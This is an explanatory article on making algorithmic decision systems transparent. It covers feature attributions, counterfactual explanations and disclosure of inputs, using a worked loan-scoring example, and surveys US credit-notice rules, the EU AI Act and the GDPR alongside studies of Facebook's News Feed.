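# Making algorithmic decision systems transparent: methods, developers' expectations and the effect on users' trust

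## What transparency means, and for whom

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or recommends one to a human who then decides. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to rank job candidates, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and farmers to decide when to plant or spray. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, divides the underlying operations into prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering. The definition includes systems that only recommend because, as the article points out, their suggestions have often already influenced the human who makes the final decision. Some systems are simple, such as a credit scorecard that adds up points for items in an application. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past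 data, and even the people who built them may struggle to explain a particular result.

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 in response to widespread discrimination in lending, as O'Shaughnessy (2023) recounts in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* gave refused applicants a right to the specific reasons for the refusal. The amendments also mention "empirically derived" credit systems, so legislators were already considering statistical scoring. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that the duty to explain serves two purposes. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, and it helps applicants improve their application or correct an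 error. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" came later, in the 2010s, when Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska applied it to the algorithms that newsrooms use.

### Developers, users and affected people

A developer is anyone who designs, builds or manages an algorithmic decision system, including engineers, data scientists, product managers and interface designers. A user, such as a loan officer, nurse or farmer, works directly with the system's output. An affected person is someone whom the decision concerns, and who may never see the system or know that it exists. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, but call the three groups AI practitioners, users and decision subjects. In their medical example, the doctor is the user and the patient is the decision subject. The patient does not operate the system, but can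 still change doctors if its recommendation seems unfair.

Not everyone divides people up this way, and the word "user" is especially ambiguous. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) counts a person waiting for a credit decision or a criminal sentence as a user. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, list seven groups, including the general public, watchdog organisations, and regulators and auditors. Regulators and auditors check what others have built, but they neither build the system nor work with it, and it makes no decisions about them. One person can also hold two roles. A farmer who follows a planting recommendation on his own land, for example, both uses the system and bears the result.

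In an invented example, a bank's model scores each loan applicant, and the bank approves loans at 50 points or more. An applicant with a low income and missed payments on earlier debts gets 25 points, so the bank refuses her loan. A loan officer sees the score and has the authority to question it.

The applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, whether the bank has those facts right (the missed payments might belong to someone with a similar name), and what would have to change for her to reach 50. She may also want to know whether a person looked at her application, and whom she can ask to look again.

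The loan officer has to decide whether to accept this applicant's score of 25. That depends on how often the model is wrong about similar applicants and on what information it leaves out. The officer may know something the model was not given, such as that the applicant missed the payments during a hospital stay and has since caught up.

The developer of a credit model deals with thousands of applications and cares about any one of them mainly as a sign of whether the model weighs factors such as missed payments sensibly or has picked up an accidental pattern in the data. In Weller's example from image recognition, a system that reliably tells wolves from huskies in test pictures might be relying on the snow in the background, and would then probably fail on new pictures. A developer who discovers this can repair the system, but a similar discovery about a credit model would be of little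 use to an applicant who needs the money this month.

The explanation "low income, missed payments" is therefore a reasonable start for the applicant, but it gives the loan officer no error rate, and the developer probably knew it already.

### Transparency and its parts

Transparency means giving people true, relevant and understandable information about a system, its use and its decisions. This is close to the definition in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE. The draft treats transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular group of people. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. These conditions exclude a refusal letter that gives a false reason, and the model's complete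 source code sent to an applicant who cannot read it. Because what is meaningful depends on the recipient, the draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. The same system could score well for accident investigators and badly for its users.

Guidelines for AI often include transparency as a principle, but there is less agreement on what it means. Winfield and colleagues and O'Shaughnessy both cite a survey that found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treats transparency as a means of understanding and challenging outcomes. In a British research council's principles of robotics, it means that people dealing with a robot should be able to tell that it is a machine. Developers also have their own definitions.

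Explanation is the most researched form of transparency. An explanation describes either why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Weller uses the common terms for these, local and global explanation. A local explanation might be "your income and your missed payments brought you down to 25", and a global one might be "payment history counts for most, then income".

Two common forms of local explanation are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, so the applicant would learn how much her income and her missed payments each lowered her score. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as an income high enough to raise her score to 50. Either kind can be wrong. The explanation often comes from a second program because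 the model provides none, and the two are not guaranteed to agree. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

Input disclosure means telling people which data about them a system used, where the data came from and, sometimes, how much each item counted, although this last part overlaps with feature attribution. It does not require explaining how the model produced its result. If the bank names the credit bureau that supplied the payment record, the applicant can check the record without understanding the model.

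Documentation is a written record of a system's purpose, data, tested performance and limits, kept for people outside the team that built it. Any answer to the loan officer's question about error rates would be in this record.

Winfield and colleagues and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky both call explainability a subset of transparency, but they mean different things by it. In the IEEE draft, explainability is the transparency that reaches people who are not experts. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky instead distinguish it by the kind of information it covers. Explainability tools deal with how a model arrives at its results, and leave out what the system is for, what quantity it maximises, where its data came from, how it affects society and who answers for it. In one of their examples, a price-setting tool might be sold as a way to find prices that reflect the market when it really maximises profits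 for property owners. Even an accurate explanation of a single price might not reveal this.

The second way of making the distinction fits the loan case better. Even with a perfectly faithful and readable explanation of her 25 points, the applicant cannot tell whether the bank ever tested the model on people like her, or who is responsible if the model is wrong.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

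Advocates of transparency often say that it builds trust. Much of the disagreement over that claim comes from using "trust" to refer to an attitude, a property and a behaviour.

The usual definition of trust comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), researchers on trust in AI use this definition more than any other. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are essential to it. A loan officer who could check every score without effort would not need to trust the scores, and neither would one with nothing to lose from a bad loan.

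Other authors had defined trust as an intention, meaning a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See arranged these in a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape the attitude of trust, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, which means following the system's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. A loan officer with forty files to close by evening, for example, might accept every score without believing any of them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". One of the seven practitioners whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed likewise said that a user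 may follow a recommendation only because they have no other solution.

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust belongs to the person who trusts, that trustworthiness belongs to the person or thing trusted, and that both depend on the task. For example, a model may deserve trust on car loans but not on mortgages. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that people can distrust something trustworthy or trust something that isn't.

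The research literature is not always careful about what trustworthiness means. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) gives two definitions side by side: the property that leads people to trust a system, and the property that justifies their trust. A system can easily have one without the other. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 94% when they said they were in a rush. Saying "because I have to make copies", an empty reason, worked 93% of the time. Letting somebody copy a few pages is a much smaller matter than accepting a refused loan, but Weller's worry that the person who hears an explanation may not be the one who benefits from it applies to both. A lender could placate refused applicants with empty reasons without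 improving its model.

For this reason Lee and See wanted designers to aim for calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the machine can actually do, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust) can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

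The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the bank's model is right about 90 applicants in every 100. An officer who always follows it makes ten mistakes, and would make none by overriding it in exactly those ten cases. Any disclosure that brought the officer closer to this would be a success, even though it would reduce reliance and perhaps trust as well.

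Researchers can ask people about their trust, but they have to observe behaviour to learn about reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that separating the two gives a fuller picture of what transparency does. It also matters whose trust is at stake, because the refused applicant, unlike a user, has no output to follow or override. She can accept the decision, contest it or try another bank. One practitioner interviewed by Vereschak and colleagues was satisfied that trust was intact as long as users kept using the product and few people complained. Those may be tolerable rough signs of users' trust, but they are worthless for an applicant who does not know that a model scored her.

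### Three views of how to be transparent

People who agree that the bank owes some transparency disagree about what it should provide. Some want it to explain each decision, which would give the applicant the reasons for her 25 points. Others want it to disclose that it used an automated system and which data went in, without having to explain the reasoning. A third group wants it to document the model for others to check, since no single applicant can see a pattern that runs through thousands of refusals. O'Shaughnessy gives a reason to involve outsiders, which is that when only developers use the information, they produce it, judge it and decide what follows from it.

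A bank could do all of these, but each takes effort and depends on an assumption that supporters of the others doubt. Explanations are of little use unless they are true to the model and developers can put them in words that applicants understand. The case for disclosure depends on what users and affected people ask for, and on whether a list of data gives them enough to act on. Documentation helps only if somebody competent reads it and has the power to object. Supporters of all three also tend to promise more trust. Whether any of these practices increases trust is a separate question from whether any of them helps a loan officer tell a sound 25 from a mistaken one, and a practice may do one without the other.

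## Explaining each decision

A refused loan applicant has to decide what to do next while knowing almost nothing about why she was refused. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an explanation could help her understand the refusal, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change to get the loan next time.

A decision is especially hard to contest without an explanation. The applicant can't object that the bank has its facts wrong unless she knows which facts counted against her. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they cannot see why an algorithm decided against them. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide from Austria's social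 affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

The applicant may also be the only person who can spot certain mistakes. If the missed payments on her record are someone else's, the record still looks normal to the bank. An auditor who tests the model on thousands of past loans won't find the error either, because the model is working as it should. The applicant would see it as soon as she heard that missed payments had counted against her. A full list of the data would reveal it too, but she would have to check every item, including many that didn't affect the decision.

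Wachter and colleagues argue that a person can act on an explanation of a decision without understanding the inside of the model. They largely accept that modern models are too complicated to explain to the people they affect. They point out that the large neural networks of 2017 already had more than ten million adjustable numbers, while people can keep about seven items in mind. But to act on an explanation, a person needs to know how the result depended on the facts about her, and there are several ways to tell her.

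### Feature attributions

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and missed payments, and the bank compares each applicant with a reference applicant who has a high income and no missed payments. There are four possible cases, and the threshold for approval is still 50 points.

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 60 | Approve |
| Low | No | 50 | Approve |
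| High | Yes | 45 | Refuse |
| Low | Yes | 25 | Refuse |

The applicant, in the last row, scores 35 points less than the reference applicant. A feature attribution divides those 35 points between her income and her missed payments. This is difficult because the effect of each depends on the other. A low income lowers the score by 10 points for someone who has never missed a payment (60 to 50) but by 20 for someone who has (45 to 25). Missed payments lower it by 15 points at a high income and by 25 at a low one. The two smaller reductions add up to only 25 points, and the two larger ones to 45.

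The usual solution is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. A fact's Shapley value is the average change it produces across every possible order of swaps.

- If income goes first, it takes 10 points off the score, and missed payments then take off 25.
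- If missed payments go first, they take off 15 points, and income then takes off 20.

The average is −15 for income and −20 for missed payments, which together account for the 35-point gap. Of those 35 points, 10 come from the combination of low income and missed payments, and the Shapley calculation splits them evenly between the two factors.

For any number of inputs, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

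Here F is the full set of inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i. f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The square bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains only the other input, and each case has a weight of one half.

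Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer this way of dividing the points. They prove that, among all explanations that consist of a starting value plus a number for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and the numbers must add up to the model's actual output, which they call local accuracy. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall.

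SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the model's expected output, which is the score one would predict without any of the applicant's data, rather than from a single reference applicant as in the loan example. f(S) becomes the expected score given only the applicant's values for the inputs in S. If the average score were 48, the applicant's SHAP values would sum to −23 instead of −35, although nothing about her or the model had changed. An attribution therefore means little to her unless the bank also states what it compared her with.

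The calculation is easy for a simple scorecard. If the inputs are independent, each SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, the average applicant has missed half a payment, and this applicant has missed three. The SHAP value for missed payments is then −25. Complex models need much more computation, because even 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It may also treat the inputs as independent when they are not, and can then score combinations that rarely occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

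LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. It generates variations on the applicant's data, collects the model's score for each, and gives more weight to variations that resemble her. It then looks for a formula that matches these scores well, with a penalty for complexity. The result depends on the weights. In the loan example, ignoring the penalty, suppose the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, each case that differs in one fact has 1/2, and the case that differs in both has 1/5. The least-squares fit deducts 17 points for income and 22 for missed payments, and gives her a score of 26, compared with her real score of 25. With equal weights, the deductions are 15 and 20, and the score is 27.5.

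Lundberg and Lee trace this problem to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, and derive weights that make the same kind of fit return the Shapley values. Wachter and colleagues are more sceptical that the whole approach can inform the public. They show that simple local approximations can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even when the model has only one input, and they doubt that non-experts can interpret the results. Separately, such numbers may not describe the model accurately, and even accurate numbers can mislead.

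### Counterfactual explanations

If the applicant receives the correct Shapley values, −15 for income and −20 for missed payments, she might reasonably conclude that the two matter about equally. She might also add the points back to her score, get 45 without the missed payments or 40 with a higher income, and conclude that she has to fix both.

That would be a mistake. Clearing the missed payments alone would raise her score to 50, which is enough for approval, while a high income alone would raise it only to 45. The attribution of −20 averages the points that missed payments take off at a high income (15) and at a low one (25). Her income is low, so clearing the missed payments would add 25 points.

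A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have led to a different decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. Everything else about the person stays the same, and ideally the change is the smallest one that gives the result the person wants.

To find it, they propose searching for altered data x′ that solves this problem:

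$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the target score, which is 50 in the loan case. The first term is large when the score for the altered data is far from the target, and the second grows as the altered data move away from the real data. λ sets the balance between them. The developer solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. This is like training a model, except that training changes the model and keeps the data fixed. Because the search can get stuck on a poor answer, the developer runs it from several random starting points, which can also produce different explanations to choose from.

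Much depends on how the developer measures the distance d, since pounds of income and numbers of missed payments are on different scales. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people in the data typically are from the median. If incomes typically lie £8,000 from the median, a rise of £15,000 counts as about 1.9. If missed payments typically lie one from the median, clearing three of them counts as 3. Using a sum of absolute differences also tends to select a large change to one or two inputs over small changes to all of them, which keeps the explanation short. But the measure reflects how much people in the data vary, not how much effort a change takes. The pay rise counts as the smaller change, although the applicant may find it much harder to get a raise than to pay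 off her debts.

Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted score. A plain squared distance gave impossible values, such as a race of −0.3 when race could only be 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the method produced a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. The measure based on absolute deviations gave usable answers. One student needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.0, and also needed to be white. The student could not follow this as advice, but it was evidence that the network treated black students differently.

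Race may have affected a decision even if a counterfactual explanation doesn't mention it, because each counterfactual covers only some of the facts the decision depends on. For example, an applicant who is told only about her missed payments can't tell whether her income also counted.

### Rules and similar past cases

Older systems were often built from rules, so their decisions could be explained with those rules. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used rules to identify bacteria. One rule gave a likely species, with a strength of 0.8, if a stain test and the organism's shape gave certain results. Wachter and colleagues point out that such explanations are close to counterfactuals. A rule that recommends a tax cut when inflation is high and there is a trade deficit implies that it would not recommend the cut if either condition were absent.

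In the loan example, the short rule that the bank refuses anyone with missed payments covers every decision. Income changes the score in every comparison but never the decision. Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, gives income 0 and missed payments −1. Low income therefore explains the 25 points but not the refusal. Developers tend to explain the score because the model produces it, but the applicant asked about the decision.

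Real credit models have many more inputs, and a rule that covers all their decisions may be too long to read. A shorter rule can describe a group of similar applicants, but it will be wrong about some of them or won't apply to anyone outside the group.

An explanation by similar past cases leaves the reader to infer the general pattern. The loan officer might see the records of ten earlier borrowers with low incomes and missed payments, seven of whom later fell behind. This could be more useful than a pair of numbers, because the officer can look for a relevant difference, such as the applicant's hospital stay. The applicant would learn less, because the bank has to protect the other borrowers' privacy and their defaults don't tell her what to change. Seeing a similar applicant whom the bank approved would help her more, because the difference between the two is in effect a counterfactual.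 The developer still has to decide what counts as similar, which is the same problem as choosing a distance. Unless the model itself compares cases, the examples show only what happened to similar people and may have little to do with how the model reached the score.

### Reasons that a person cannot act on

The main objection to explaining decisions to the people they affect is that the explanation may be based on something they can't change. Suppose the bank's model also used age, and the closest counterfactual for a 24-year-old was that she would have got the loan at 35. That explanation could be true, but she couldn't use it to get a loan now.

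Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, and that the choice of counterfactual should take into account whether a person can alter the input. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals, so that an applicant who cannot change her age may still learn that a smaller loan or a cleared debt would be enough. They also suggest changing related inputs together, such as income and career, so that the alternative is realistic.

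Research on algorithmic recourse makes feasibility part of the search. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things within her control. Instead of looking for the nearest data that would get approval, the developer looks for the least costly action:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)\ge 50$$

A(x) is the set of changes open to this applicant, and c(a) is the cost or effort of each. The set would exclude becoming younger, and it might include gaining a qualification but not losing one. Sometimes no change in the set is enough, which is also useful to know because it means the bank will refuse her whatever she does.

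The approach works only if the developer knows which actions are feasible and what each would lead to, and both are difficult to know. A better-paid job may raise the applicant's income but reset her time with her current employer to zero, which could lower her score. Wachter and colleagues' method does not account for such connections. They argue that this is acceptable for finding errors in data, since one wrong entry need not affect another, and that a reliable causal model is often too difficult to build. Their defence is weaker when the aim is to give advice. In their diabetes example, a woman learns that a different insulin level would have given her a risk score of 0.51. This describes how the model's score depends on her insulin level, but her doctor would still have to work out what treatment, if any, would help.

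Even "clear the missed payments" can be hard to act on. If the record belongs to someone else, the applicant can ask for a correction and reach 50 straight away. If the debts are hers, paying them off may leave the late payments on her record, and she may have to wait. By then the bank may have a new model or a higher threshold, so an explanation of the current model doesn't guarantee her a loan.

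Recourse is also only one of the aims of an explanation. A search that treated race as fixed would have produced the advice that the law student get a better exam score, and would have hidden the evidence of discrimination. Similarly, an applicant can't change her age, but she may want to challenge a bank that uses it. It would be better to give her the reasons for the refusal, including any she can't change, and a feasible route to approval if one exists.

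### US notices of credit refusal

In the 1970s, Congress gave people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons, and that right still applies in December 2026. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Notices usually give up to four reasons, often in standard wording, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

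The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has withdrawn some of its guidance on how to do this. A 2022 circular addressed refusals by lenders that use complex algorithms. It stated that the notice duty still applied to lenders that used AI or machine learning in any part of a credit decision, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Another circular covered the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

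The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. None of the changes listed in another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concerns refusal notices. The new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for particular groups.

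A notice of reasons can't replace the effects test. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that gives "rental history" as a reason may be accurate, but the applicant can't know whether rental history counts against one group more than another. PYMNTS adds that the applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the record.

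In the loan example, the bank could list missed payments and low income, which both lowered the score. The applicant would then know what to check and might find an error, but she would not learn that only the missed payments changed the outcome. According to Shanklin and colleagues, one purpose of the US duty is to help applicants improve, but a list of principal reasons only partly does this.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

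The EU's AI Act contains a right to explanation that covers more than credit. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision about her that it based on output from a high-risk AI system in any Annex III category except critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

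She is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so the bank would have to provide the explanation even if it had bought its model from another company. It would presumably have to describe how the loan officer used the score as well as why the score was low. A US notice of reasons need not cover how the officer used the score. Article 86 does not prescribe a method, so an attribution, a counterfactual or a plain account in words might all be acceptable. BEUC, which campaigned for the right, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively.

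Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes the other law to be mainly the EU's data protection law, which provides that right for decisions based solely on automated processing. On that reading, Article 86 matters most when a person decides with a model's help, as the loan officer does.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, kept that date for Article 86 but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 therefore formally applies before the classification it depends on. The most natural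 reading is that the right will have no practical effect until December 2027, although a court could decide that the existing list in Annex III is enough for the right to take effect sooner.

Even then, many systems may be exempt. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private bank that introduced a credit model in 2026 and didn't change its design might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Banks do update their models, but it is debatable whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

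European borrowers may have a better option under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review by the lender. The processing doesn't have to be fully automatic, so she would keep these rights even though a loan officer was involved. SmarterArticles also reports that the EU's highest court, in a 2025 data protection case, suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The refused applicant would then learn that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed payments.

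## Disclosing the use of automation and its inputs

If an applicant is refused credit because her record includes someone else's missed payments, even a perfect explanation of the refusal will be based on the wrong person's data. To correct the record, she needs to know that a model scored her, that it used a payment record, and which credit bureau supplied it. Supporters of disclosure want organisations to give people these facts before trying to explain a model's reasoning.

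### The case for disclosure first

People can't question a system they don't know exists. An applicant who thinks a bank employee reviewed and rejected her application won't ask how the model reached its decision or request a human review. Even insiders may not know about the system. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning systems, mentions reports of managers who were unaware that a screening tool was discarding many of the applicants for their vacancies.

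Readers also need little expertise to use these disclosures. A loan applicant doesn't have to understand Shapley values to notice that her file lists a loan she never took out. She knows many of the facts in her file better than the bank does and can check them against her own statements, but she can't check an explanation of how the model works. If the bank names its source, she can have the error corrected there, which may also keep it from reaching the next lender.

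The bank already holds the data and knows where it got them. It can disclose them however complicated the model is, and whether or not a loan officer made the final decision.

*Transparency for whom?*, by van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues, describes an invented case in which a woman called Denise applies to her bank for life insurance and is refused within minutes. She wants to know what data the bank used and how it got them. Her lawyer finds a list of the inputs on a web page the bank provides. It includes her membership of Facebook groups, one of which campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. The lawyer realises that the system may be using the group as a proxy for genetic information, and he can raise this with the bank without understanding the model. However, a list won't expose every proxy. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that a model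 can infer a protected characteristic from inputs that all look justifiable.

### Levels of disclosure

Disclosure can range from one sentence on a form to a full account of how much each input counted toward the decision. The table shows what the bank in the loan example might disclose.

| Level | What the bank might write | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A computer model scored your application. | Ask for reasons, or for a person to review the decision |
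| Inputs and sources | We used the income you stated and a payment record from a credit bureau. | Object to an input, or ask the bureau for her record |
| Her own values | The record shows three missed payments. | Find an error and have it corrected |
| Weights | Missed payments lowered your score more than your income did. | Judge which error or change is worth pursuing |
| Accuracy or confidence | The model is right about 90 applicants in 100. | Argue that her case may be one of the mistakes |

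Only the third level, showing the applicant her own values, would expose the mistaken record. A list of inputs would tell her that the bank looks at payment history, which any applicant would expect. The bank should also show her any values it has inferred, such as an income estimated from her postcode, because she won't find them in her own records.

Weights are hard to disclose accurately because the effect of one input can depend on another, as with income and missed payments in the loan example. Disclosing weights therefore has all the difficulties of feature attribution.

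An accuracy figure of 90 in 100 may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for applicants who score 25, because the bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. It would help such an applicant more to learn that the model was trained on few people like her, which would be a good reason to ask for a review. Anik and Bunt (2021) designed explanations that describe the data used to train a system, and studied them with 27 participants. An applicant can't correct those data, because they are other people's records, but she might learn from a description whether they include people in her position.

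### Experiments with Facebook's News Feed

The best-known study of people who discover a hidden algorithm dates from 2013, when Facebook's News Feed already showed users only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, and asked each whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered posts. They thought they missed posts because they had scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

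The researchers then showed participants their own feeds in a tool called FeedVis. One column listed every post by their friends, and the other listed only those Facebook had shown them. Other screens sorted friends by how often their posts appeared and let participants move friends and posts between the categories.

Many participants were surprised, and 19 were dissatisfied or angry, including some who had known about the filter. Seven had wrongly assumed that certain friends didn't post, and others had wrongly believed that a friend had chosen not to share things with them. On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filtering, often because the hidden posts turned out to be birthday greetings and other exchanges that didn't concern them.

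Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Of these, 83% said they had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they "liked". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

This was a small study with no comparison group, and the follow-up relied on self-reports. Besides disclosing that the filter existed, it showed participants exactly which posts they had missed. Its most useful finding for other systems may be that participants who had been on Facebook longer were no more likely to know about the filter. Those who knew tended to post, change their settings or manage a page, and so could compare results. A loan applicant meets a credit model perhaps once in several years and sees a single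 result, so she has much less chance of discovering it herself.

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) report an online experiment that tested four kinds of written explanation of the same feed: "what", "how", "why" and "objective". All four made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent. In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) report that the "what" and "how" explanations worked better than the other two, and that more than half of the participants hadn't known that an algorithm selected their posts. The weak result on correctness is to be expected, because people can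 learn from a general description that a system filters or scores, but they need to see their own data to find a mistake in their own case.

Facebook disclosed very little at the time of both experiments, but it has since added explanations. In 2017 it introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements and a page listing the attributes it had inferred about each user. According to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, researchers tested these by running their own advertising campaigns and found that the explanations of ads were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook later extended the button to ordinary posts. Social Media Today reports that, for posts, the button lists factors such as how often the user interacts with the person who posted, the type of post and its popularity.

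Users now get more information, but Guo and Wei (2026) write in *Behind the Feed* that the cues differ between platforms and are not always easy to find, and that it is hard to tell whether they make companies more accountable or only make users better informed. FeedVis was persuasive because participants could compare the filtered feed with the unfiltered one. The platforms' own cues do not allow this comparison, so somebody who presses Facebook's button has to take the answer on trust.

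### Disclosure under the GDPR

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required several of these levels of disclosure. Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person herself, such as the income on her application form. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit bureau's record, and requires the organisation to name the source. Article 15 lets her request a copy of her data and any available information about their source.

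All three articles also require the organisation to disclose the existence of certain automated decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the decisions' significance and likely consequences for her. This duty applies at least to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

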